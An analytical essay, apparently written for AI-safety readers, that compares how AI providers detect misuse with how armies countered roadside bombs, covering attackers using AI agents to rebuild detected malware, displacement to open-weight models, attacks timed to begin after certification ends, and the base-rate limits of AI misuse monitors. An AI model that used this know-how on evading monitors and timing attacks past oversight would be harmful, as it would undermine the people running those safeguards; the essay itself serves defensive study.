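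AI misusers adapt much faster than bombers. Suppose an attacker needs 30 attempts to find a way past a defence. An AI misuser who makes one attempt every two minutes needs an hour, while a bomber who learns from one attempt every three days needs three months.

A provider can slow attackers' learning by delaying bans. If it bans an account a week after the session that revealed the misuse, the user has to guess which of that week's requests led to the ban. He could also do harm during that week, so the provider still has to refuse dangerous requests immediately, and he can learn something from each refusal. But the provider learns from failed attacks too. An army could study a bomb that didn't go off only if troops found it, whereas a provider receives a copy of every failed request and can study it for as long as it keeps its records.

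### How fast methods and remedies spread

In November 2025, Anthropic documented an espionage group that let Claude run one stage of an attack after another. Ten months later, it reported the same method in every class of attacker it had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of the necessary software. One French-speaking hacktivist who used such a framework in the spring of 2026 got inside at least 14 of 42 target organisations. A criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days by repeating one successful approach with small changes.

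Bomb-making spread more slowly than software does because it took practice. It also depended on skilled builders being present, so their skill was unavailable when they left for the winter, whereas a downloaded program works just as well when its author is away.

Copying also helps the defender. Amoroso notes that attackers with similar aims in similar surroundings tend to settle on the same proven tactics, which analysts can then describe and counter. Attackers then change their tactics, so the descriptions need regular updating. A provider that learns to recognise one public framework may likewise recognise many of the people who use it, until they modify it.

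Armies took years to field some of their countermeasures. The second generation of jammers arrived only in April 2008, and the MRAP programme started 17 months after commanders asked for better vehicles. Factories had to build the jammers and trucks, ships or aircraft had to carry them, and crews had to learn to use them.

An AI provider can update one service, and the change can apply to every customer's next request. Before switching on a new classifier, it can replay stored traffic to count the past attacks the classifier would have caught and the harmless customers it would have interrupted. An army could not rerun past convoys to test a new jammer. The provider can also run the classifier alongside the live service without letting it block anything, as Anthropic did in December 2025.

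A provider takes longer to notice that its defences need to change than to change them. Two of the operations in Anthropic's report ran on stolen keys, one for about three weeks and the other for about a month. If a provider takes 25 days to notice a campaign and two days to build and install a remedy, halving the time to notice saves 12.5 days, while halving the time to build and install saves one.

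Some attacks also finish before defenders can update their monitoring. In one break-in, extortionists went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A classifier improved the next morning would protect only later targets.

On balance, people who misuse AI agents learn faster than bombers did, and AI providers can respond much faster than the army could. But a provider has this speed advantage only within its own service, and most victims' computers are outside it.

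### Malware that agents rebuilt after each detection

A Russian espionage operation shows what happens on those computers. Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-20006, and its evidence is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and companies that make military drones.

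Security products recognise malicious programs partly by their signatures. In the past, a spy group used a program until the makers of these products learned to detect it. The group then had to spend time and money on a replacement, so good detection made spying more expensive.

GTG-20006 used AI agents to replace detected malware. The agents checked whether any security product had detected the group's malware. If one had, they modified, rebuilt and retested the program until nothing detected it. The new version then went to the servers from which victims' computers would download it. The human operators stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions.

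Some of the malware also blocked security updates on a victim's computer, so a new signature might never arrive, however quickly the antivirus maker wrote it. An AI provider doesn't have that problem, because a customer can't stop it from updating its own servers.

Anthropic concludes that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get past detections faster than defenders can produce them. This weakens but doesn't refute the argument of Hutchins and colleagues that intruders have to reuse their tools to keep costs down, because rebuilding a program changes only one part of an attack. The attack group kept returning to the same kinds of phishing and to the hotel Wi-Fi method that Microsoft also described. Signatures that detect how attackers get in may therefore stay useful longer than signatures that detect the program.

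The rebuilding beat defences on victims' computers, but that is not evidence that repeated rebuilding would beat an AI provider's monitor. An attacker can install a security product on his own machine and test malware against it in private. Another group in Anthropic's report, based in China, studied a major security product in its own laboratory and found several previously unknown flaws. But an attacker can't test a request against a provider's monitor without sending it to the provider. GTG-20006 used Claude for the rebuilding, so each round would have left traces in Anthropic's traffic.

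Anthropic's safeguards failed in a different way, since the group got Claude to do a great deal of work before Anthropic disrupted the operation. The difficulty was recognising what the group was doing, and faster updates help only after someone has noticed it.

### Where blocked users go

A user blocked by a provider may give up or move to another tool (displacement). He can settle for a weaker model from the same company, send the request to another company, or run an open-weight model himself. Anthropic's cases include all three. Its classifiers confined one biology researcher to its weakest models, the virologists' platform passed sensitive questions to competitors, and a developer of targeting software ran a model on his own network.

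How much the provider gains depends largely on how good the substitute is. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives a measurement from July 2026 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can develop a working attack from a given software flaw. K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was wider on the hardest tasks. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, while the best comparison models achieved it on an average of 20.

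A criminal who moved from an unguarded American model to K3 would therefore have succeeded less than half as often on this test. But the public versions of the American models have safeguards, which the testers had switched off. If we treat each task as one request, a criminal does better by staying with the American model only if he gets more than 42% of his requests past those safeguards, since 42% of 76.2 is about 32. TechInformed adds that K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks.

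Stricter safeguards on the American models could cut this criminal's success rate to about 32%, but no further, because he would then switch to the best open-weight model. That is still a large reduction, and for the hardest attacks the success rate with the open-weight model was close to zero. Making an attacker switch is useful in such cases because he ends up with a worse model.

It can also be a gain when the substitute is just as good but slower or more expensive to use. K3 has nearly three trillion parameters, which fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory even when compressed to half a byte each. That is far more memory than an ordinary computer has. Many criminals would have to rent suitable machines or buy access from a hosting company, which could choose to monitor the traffic.

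When attackers are displaced to models on private servers, investigators lose information because nobody is monitoring those models. Displacing an ordinary fraudster is probably still worthwhile, because the fraudster also loses ability. The decision is harder for a state espionage group that can afford its own servers. Investigators may learn more by restricting the group's account and watching it for a while, but they would then share responsibility for whatever it did in the meantime.

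### Moonshot's attempt to limit an open-weight model

The minimum capability available to attackers can rise quickly. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, three months after the test of K3, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. Moonshot said it didn't want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights.

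Moonshot had to act during training because, as AsiaOne explains, a developer has less control over a model once its files are widely distributed. A provider can respond to new misuse with quick updates, but these don't reach copies that people have already downloaded.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores on Moonshot's in-house test, in which models exploit real software flaws:

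| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts to examples of hacking, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain probably came from better general programming ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more computing used in the later stages of training, and reports that it nearly matches Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of coding agents. A model that can trace an error through a large program can use the same skill to find a way to break into one, so removing examples of hacking leaves much of its hacking ability in place.

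Moonshot still succeeded by its own standard. The uncut version would have raised the best score among these open-weight models from 85.7% to 90.5%, while the released version stayed below DeepSeek's. But the cuts do little to hinder a criminal, who can download DeepSeek's model instead. Someone with enough money and skill could also train K3.1 Pro further on the missing material. Leaving out such material protects people only if every company with a comparable model does the same.

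Moonshot's 81% and the American models' 76.2% come from different tests, and Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. But open-weight models are clearly improving. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had already found K3 much more reliable over long attacks than earlier open-weight models, and concluded that such models were quickly making the same progress that closed ones had made before them. If so, a provider's safeguards keep a particular hacking ability away from criminals only for a limited time, perhaps months.

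### Attackers who wait until the inspection ends

An attacker can also adapt by waiting until the defender stops inspecting. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyses a system that passes an assessment, receives a certificate nobody can revoke, and then operates without inspection. The attacker is an outsider who can tamper with what the system reads. If the attacker waits until the system is certified, the inspector sees exactly what the system would produce with no attacker, so no statistical test can distinguish the two cases.

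If the certificate comes after S of n tasks and each later attack succeeds with probability v, the attacker can expect v × (n − S) successes, averaged over the possible values of S. A longer assessment reduces this number when n is fixed, but not when the certificate authorises a fixed number of further tasks, H. An attacker can then cause at least H × (v − p) × (1 − γ) extra violations, where p is the rate of violations without an attack and γ is the chance that an untouched system fails to get a certificate. With 100 authorised tasks, attacks that work half the time, no violations otherwise and 95% of untouched systems passing, that is 47.5 extra violations. A stricter test doesn't change this figure as long as 95% of untouched systems still pass.

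Singh tested this on language models planning for simulated robots and on an agent handling simulated bank tasks. In the robot experiment, the attack began only after certification, and in 34 of the 36 episodes after that, the robots' planned positions were closer together than a set threshold. All 48 assessments of the banking agent ended in a certificate. Singh then continued each one through the same four tasks twice, once with the attack on and once with it off. The agent committed 96 violations in 192 tasks with the attack and none in 191 without it. One other task without the attack timed out. If it is counted as a violation, the attack added an average of 1.98 violations for every four tasks.

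The attacker doesn't need to see the certificate to infer that the assessment is over. In another experiment, a language model controlled the attack and received only hints about whether the assessment was still running, which were right 80% of the time. The average probability it gave that the assessment was over rose from 7% during the assessment to 74% afterwards. With random hints, the average rose only from 14% to 49%. There were 2.07 violations per eight uninspected tasks with the 80% accurate hints and 1.41 with the random ones, though the difference is no longer clear if missing results are counted against it.

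Continued monitoring works better than a harder entrance test. Singh's monitor keeps counting violations after certification and permanently stops the agent when there are too many. In 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, it cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the monitor's current score. It raised no alarm in another 48 deployments without an attack.

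Work was lost because the monitor stopped 45 of the 48 attacked deployments, which reduced the average number of tasks carried out from 24.00 to 12.21. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, that drop alone would have reduced violations to about 6.1. So roughly 70% of the reduction in violations came from stopping the agent, and the rest probably came from an attacker who held back to avoid an alarm.

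Someone who wants to disrupt a company could also exploit a permanent stop, and may need only to cause enough violations to shut its agent down. Bombers used hoaxes in a similar way, because a fake device could delay a search with far less effort than a real one. Singh's monitor also relies on a trustworthy record of every violation, which a benchmark supplies but an AI provider often lacks.

Singh's attacker tampers with someone else's agent, but a dishonest customer can use the same tactic. If a trusted-access programme checks a customer's credentials but doesn't monitor him after approval, he only has to behave well until then. Similarly, a road that troops had cleared became unsafe once nobody was watching it.

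### Repaired and verified software

Some defences, such as armour and software repairs, work without recognising the attack. If a company repairs a flaw in its software, an attack that depends on the flaw fails, whoever launches it and whichever model wrote it. Unlike a malware signature, the repair still works after the attacker rewrites his program.

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in Firefox 148. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. It reported 23,019 problems and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Independent security firms examined 1,752 and confirmed 90.6% as real.

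Attackers can also search for flaws. The Chinese group that studied security products also ran agents on the software of network equipment, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Defenders have an advantage because they can fix a flaw once for everyone who installs the update. But the update still has to reach each machine, so they face part of the army's delivery problem. A browser usually updates itself within days, while a hotel's network equipment may go years without an update.

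Searching also leaves doubt about what remains unfound. Formal verification removes some of that doubt with a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program has a stated property. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tried, a proof covers every input within its limits. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that many other programs reuse), the kind of work that used to take experts years.

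OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language report, describes how software converted the libraries' existing automated tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that the test programs would not crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes. The proofs total about 180 million lines. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the earlier tests had missed and prepared fixes.

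The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors that few ordinary computers use. The repairs are more widely useful because programmers can make them in the source code from which every version is compiled.

A proof also covers only what somebody thought to state. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and what to assume. Their conclusion is correct, though they work for a company that sells verification and so have an interest in it. For example, a proof that a library never crashes does not show that the program using it gives data only to people authorised to see it.

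That limit matters because many of the attacks in Anthropic's report didn't need a software bug. GTG-20006 mainly got in by abusing genuine sign-in procedures for email, and the extortionists usually started with stolen credentials. Verified code would not have stopped either. Companies need other measures against these attacks, and some of those also work without recognising the attacker. For example, a key that expires after a day is useless to a thief who finds it in public code a week later.

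## What the rarity of attacks does to alarms

A monitor or a search team has to pick out attackers from everyone else. Because attackers are rare, almost all of a detector's alarms can be false in use, even if it does well in tests. A key that expires after a day raises no false alarms, because it stops working for everyone.

### From recall to precision

Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, depends on recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate. The number of real alarms is the number of attacks times the recall. The number of false alarms is the number of harmless cases times the false-positive rate. So:

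precision = (attacks × recall) ÷ (attacks × recall + harmless cases × false-positive rate)

A hypothetical monitor flags 66% of attacks and 1.5% of harmless cases. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports similar rates with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, although its recall counts campaigns and its false-positive rate counts conversations. The table shows the hypothetical monitor's results with 100 attacks.

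| Hypothetical case | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 harmless cases | 66 | 150 | 31% |
| 10 million harmless cases | 66 | 150,000 | 0.04% |
| 10 million, plus a second check with different errors | 59 | 1,500 | 4% |
| 10 million, plus a second check that shares the first one's errors | 59 | 30,000 | 0.2% |

The monitor is equally good in the first two rows and catches the same 66 attacks. But about one in three alarms is a real attack in the first row, compared with about one in 2,270 in the second. At five minutes per alarm, reading all the alarms in the second row would take 12,500 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

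The calculation is simpler with odds. The monitor's recall divided by its false-positive rate is 44, so an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 44. Odds of 1 to 100 become 44 to 100, which is the 31% in the table, and odds of 1 to 100,000 become 44 to 100,000. For half the alarms to be real at the lower odds, the factor would have to be 100,000. Perfect recall would raise it only to 67, so nearly all the improvement has to come from fewer false positives.

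Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer break-ins. He imagined a small office network with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only 2% of its alarms would be real.

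Axelsson acknowledges that he chose these numbers himself, but published tests suggested the requirement was hard to meet. The anomaly-based detectors he reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high, though the best signature-based ones came close to meeting the requirement.

A large service also has to deal with many alarms. Daryl Pregibon told the National Academies workshop that a big telephone company had 50 million to 500 million active customers a day. A fraud detector that checked each customer once a day at Axelsson's false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 would still raise 500 to 5,000 false alarms daily.

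### When a second check multiplies the first

The second check in the table keeps 90% of real alarms. If it keeps 1% of the false ones, its factor is 90, and the two checks together have a factor of 44 × 90, or 3,960. If it keeps 20% of the false ones, its factor is 4.5 and the combined factor is 198.

Adding a third check that also had a factor of 90, and made different errors from the first two, would raise precision from 4% to 78%. However, the misses add up, as they do in route clearance, so recall would fall from 66% with one check to 59% with two and 53% with three.

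A provider can easily overestimate how accurate a second check is by measuring it on ordinary traffic. A second check that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary conversations may flag 20% of the harmless conversations that reach it, because the first check flagged those for resembling attacks. The provider needs to measure the second check on the first one's false alarms.

Google's results suggest this happens with AI monitors. The probe and the language model that Kramár and colleagues tested both did poorly on harmless security questions, so each is probably a poor check on the other for those questions. Anthropic had more success with its probe and classifier because they tended to make different mistakes.

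Landmine clearance has the same problem, and engineers in that field proposed the same remedy. *Alternatives for Landmine Detection* (Gibson and Lockwood, 2003) recommends a detector that combines several kinds of sensor. Lockwood said in RAND's press release, *$50 Million Effort Needed to Speed Removal of Deadly Landmines* (2003), that the sensors should have "distinct false alarm triggers".

### Metal fragments per mine

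According to the RAND release, deminers in Cambodia detected 200 million objects between 1992 and 1998. Of these, 90,000 were anti-personnel mines or explosives, and nearly all the rest were harmless metal. The precision was therefore 0.045%, almost the same as in the second row of the table.

The HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity, later tried a second check in Cambodia, described in *Using MINEHOUND in Cambodia and Afghanistan* (Daniels, Braunstein and Nevard, 2014). One deminer searches with a metal detector and puts a red disc on every signal. Another returns with a detector that also has ground-penetrating radar, which responds to a mine but usually not to a small metal fragment. If the radar detects nothing, the operator replaces the red disc with a blue one. Deminers dig carefully by hand under red discs and quickly, with a machine, under blue ones.

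By the end of 2013, the teams had checked 661,890 metal signals in Cambodia and found 845 mines and other explosives, one for every 783 signals. The radar marked 92% of the signals as clutter. That left about 63 careful excavations for each explosive found.

In western Afghanistan, teams got 32,841 signals for every mine, and the radar cut the number of careful excavations to 321. The radar worked better there because they were looking for large anti-tank mines and could make it less sensitive. Most of the remaining false alarms came from big pieces of metal and from plastic containers with a foil layer, which can trigger both sensors.

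Two of the three authors work for the companies that make the detector, and they warn that very rocky or uneven ground spoils the radar's results. But the trials covered many signals in real minefields. They also show that a second check can improve precision a hundredfold and still leave more than 300 alarms for each real mine.

These figures don't give a base rate for roads, because the Afghan records that Trebbi and colleagues analysed cover bombs and caches but not the harmless places that troops examined. Mine-detection engineers avoid this problem by generally expressing false alarms per unit of area or time, as Simonson notes in *Statistical Considerations in Designing Tests of Mine Detection Systems*. In HALO's Cambodian minefields, for example, the metal detectors gave a little over one false signal per square metre. That rate is useful for planning a day's work, but it isn't directly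 comparable with the percentage of harmless conversations that a classifier flags.

### Banned accounts and the base rate of misuse

AI providers publish some figures, but not the ones this calculation needs. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to the January edition (2026). The bans cover every kind of rule-breaking, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts there were in total. The nearly eightfold increase may not reflect more misuse.

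Appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. Users appealed 398,000 times in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, only 0.4% of all bans were mistakes. If the bans nobody appealed were wrong just as often as the appealed ones, Anthropic wrongly banned 1.2 million accounts. The true number is probably closer to the lower figure, because innocent people have more reason to appeal, though some of them will have gone to another company instead.

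The share of traffic that a classifier flags can set an upper limit on the base rate of attacks. Anthropic's probe and classifier, for example, would have refused 0.05% of real traffic. If every refusal had been correct and the system had missed as many attacks as it caught, attacks in the categories it covers would have made up 0.1% of the traffic. The real share is lower if some refusals were mistakes, and higher only if the system missed more than half of the attacks.

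Most benchmarks contain a far higher share of attacks than real traffic does. In the main set of split tasks that Pramod and colleagues built, 582 of the 1,165 transcripts are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would have a precision of 90% on that set. On traffic with one attack per 1,000 harmless cases, its precision would be 0.9%. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on the share of attacks. They also point out that a company can stop or review only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

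### What each error costs

An alarm with low precision can still be worth responding to if the response is expected to prevent more harm than it causes by disturbing someone harmless. At the 0.04% precision in the table, a missed attack would have to do about 2,270 times as much harm as a false alarm to justify responding.

Deminers accept a ratio like that because a missed mine can kill. But false alarms make misses more likely. MIT Technology Review describes deminers who lose patience after hundreds of harmless scraps and misjudge the one mine among them. RAND reports that missed mines cause more than a quarter of accidents among deminers.

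People watching computer alarms may react the same way. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but research on operators in power stations and factories led him to expect that most would stop trusting a system by the time half its alarms were false. In every row of the table, more than half the alarms are false.

A convoy that stops for a heap of rubbish it mistakes for a bomb loses time and is an easier target while it waits. An AI user whose request is wrongly refused usually loses only a few minutes. Someone whose conversation is sent to a human reviewer loses some privacy, perhaps without noticing, and a wrongly banned business may lose a tool that its staff use all day.

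Providers can make false alarms less annoying by hiding them, but a user who doesn't know their request was downgraded can't complain about it, so the provider loses its easiest way of finding mistakes. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic agreed to tell people when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. These notices also help attackers, as any visible refusal does.

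The harm from a missed attack varies more in AI misuse than in roadside bombing. A bomb may kill the crew of a vehicle, but it explodes only once. A misuse campaign may produce only unread spam, or it may continue for weeks and harm thousands of people.

A long campaign gives the monitor more chances to detect the attacker. If a monitor had an independent 10% chance of flagging each session, it would flag 88% of 20-session campaigns at least once. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a disguise that works in the first session may work in all 20.

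A provider's response to an alarm should depend on the alarm's precision, since some responses do much more harm than others when the alarm is false. At 0.04%, a second automatic check is reasonable because it takes only some computing. At 4%, refusing every flagged request would turn away about 25 harmless users for each attacker, which might be acceptable for help with a biological weapon but not for help with an advertising email. Neither figure would justify a ban. HALO's deminers make a similar choice when they dig quickly under blue discs and slowly under red ones. The second detector increased the area each deminer cleared by only 10% to 20% in ground with little metal, but doubled it in ground with a lot of metal.

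### Misses that nobody counts

An army could calculate a find-and-clear rate because most of the bombs it missed exploded. A provider cannot calculate an equivalent rate for misuse, since even the victim of a fraud may not know about it.

The provider can therefore count the attacks it caught but not the total. If it caught 66, there might have been 100 or 6,600. Recall in real use is unknown, and published recall figures come from tests in which researchers knew where the attacks were.

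Reviewers would find very few missed attacks by reading a random sample of unflagged traffic. In the example with 10 million harmless cases, the monitor misses 34 attacks among about 9.85 million unflagged cases, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 290,000 cases to find one. The cases that the second check dismissed are a better place to look, but a reviewer would still need to read about 22,500 for each missed attack.

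HALO avoids this problem because its teams dig at every metal-detector signal, including those the radar marked as clutter. They would therefore find any mine that the radar had mislabelled as clutter, and Daniels and colleagues report that the teams found none in Cambodia. Digging at every signal can't reveal a mine that the metal detector missed.

Comparing two monitors gives another estimate of the total number of attacks. Suppose one monitor finds 60 confirmed attacks and another finds 50, with 40 found by both. The second monitor caught two-thirds of the attacks that the first one found. If it caught two-thirds of all attacks, there were 75 in total. This assumes that the second monitor is equally likely to catch attacks the first one missed. If the same attacks are easy for both to detect, there were more than 75, and the provider will overestimate its recall.

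Leads from outside, such as WhatsApp's warning about the scammers in Cambodia, are more independent. A provider could record how often its own monitors had already flagged the accounts that outsiders report. This would measure the monitors' recall on real attackers, though only for misuse that outsiders can see.

### The ADE 651

Iraq's experience with the ADE 651 shows how long people may rely on a worthless detector when they can't see its misses. The device was a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna, and its British seller, James McCormick, claimed that it detected explosives. Sentencing him in *R v James McCormick*, Judge Hone (2013) found that he had sold more than 7,000 to Iraq and other buyers. McCormick charged between $2,500 and $30,000 for a device that cost less than $50. Its antenna was disconnected, and it detected explosives no better than chance.

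A detector that flags cars at random will flag the same share of harmless cars as of cars with bombs. An alarm from it therefore multiplies the odds that a car has a bomb by 1, leaving them unchanged.

Soldiers could still easily believe the device worked. If one car in 100,000 carries a bomb, a guard who waves through every car the antenna doesn't react to will be right 99,999 times out of 100,000, but he would do just as well with no device.

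False alarms didn't necessarily reduce trust either. Truthdig's *Magic Bomb Wand Would Be Funny if It Didn’t Kill People* quotes a New York Times report that police who found nothing in a car might blame the alarm on perfume, air fresheners or the driver's gold fillings. Such explanations can make a false alarm look like proof that the device is very sensitive. According to Al-Monitor's *Fake bomb detectors still endanger Iraqis* (2015), guards asked people whether they had been to the dentist, and some Iraqis renamed the device the "detector of dental fillings".

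The misses did far more harm but were hard to trace. A bomb that passed a checkpoint exploded somewhere else, and the guards who had let it through might never find out. Even the court could not prove that the detector had caused any particular death, partly because Iraqi checkpoints used other detectors as well. Hone still concluded that the fraud had "in all probability" contributed to deaths and injuries.

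The NZ Herald quotes a police captain who said his men had found the device useless "time and again", and reports that needless stops caused a permanent rush-hour traffic jam in Baghdad. An American general said he had no confidence in it. DefenceTalk's *Iraq explosives detection gadget does not work* quotes the reply of an Iraqi general named Jabiri, who said he didn't care "whether it's magic or scientific" as long as it detected bombs. That standard was sensible, but he had no way of checking whether the device met it.

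Iraqi officials were still defending the device in 2015, two years after its seller, McCormick, received a ten-year sentence. The prime minister ordered its removal in July 2016, after a truck bomb in Baghdad killed at least 175 people. Security forces were still using it the following evening, according to Global News' *Iraq PM orders removal of fake bomb-detection wands following deadly Baghdad bombing* (2016). *Iraq finally bans fake bomb detectors after July 3 blast* (Hendawi, 2016) reports that checkpoints had by then used it for nearly a decade.

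A bad AI monitor could seem to work for similar reasons, though it is unlikely to be a fraud of this kind. Almost all the traffic it passed would be harmless. A reviewer reading a flagged conversation about computer security could usually find something suspicious in it. And few victims of the attacks it missed would know to complain to the provider.

### Planted test cases

In 2009 a guard and a driver for The New York Times, both with firearms licences, drove two rifles and ammunition through nine checkpoints that used the ADE 651. Nobody detected the weapons, according to the account Truthdig quotes. If each checkpoint had an even chance of finding them, the weapons would get through all nine only once in 512 attempts. The checks weren't fully independent, since it was the same car each time, but this drive was in effect the test that Iraq needed, and it gave clearer evidence than years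 of ordinary use.

HALO runs such tests every day. Before a team starts on a minefield in Cambodia, it buries two harmless dummies of each expected type, one level with the surface and one at 13 centimetres, the required clearance depth. The operator adjusts the radar until it responds to all of them with as few false alarms as possible. The team repeats the check during the day because changes in soil moisture and temperature can alter the results.

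An AI provider can do the same by sending known attacks through test accounts and counting how many its monitors flag. If they flag 66 out of 100, their recall on attacks of that kind is probably between about 57% and 75%. Running each layer separately on these attacks would also show whether the layers miss the same ones. The provider would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its monitors or whenever customers started using the service differently.

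Planted attacks could also keep reviewers alert. In the third row of the table, a reviewer sees 59 real attacks among about 1,560 alarms. If 100 planted attacks reached the same reviewer, nearly one alarm in ten would be a real or planted attack, and the provider could see which planted attacks the reviewer dismissed. This works only if the planted attacks look like real ones, because a reviewer who learns to recognise them will do well on the test without getting better at catching real attacks.

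The main weakness of testing with planted attacks is that testers can plant only the attacks they think of. Axelsson reviewed an evaluation of signature-based detectors done for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors. Pramod and colleagues likewise expect benchmark results to overstate real safety, because a real attacker can always try something new. A recall of 66% on planted attacks therefore probably overstates recall against attackers who invent their own methods.
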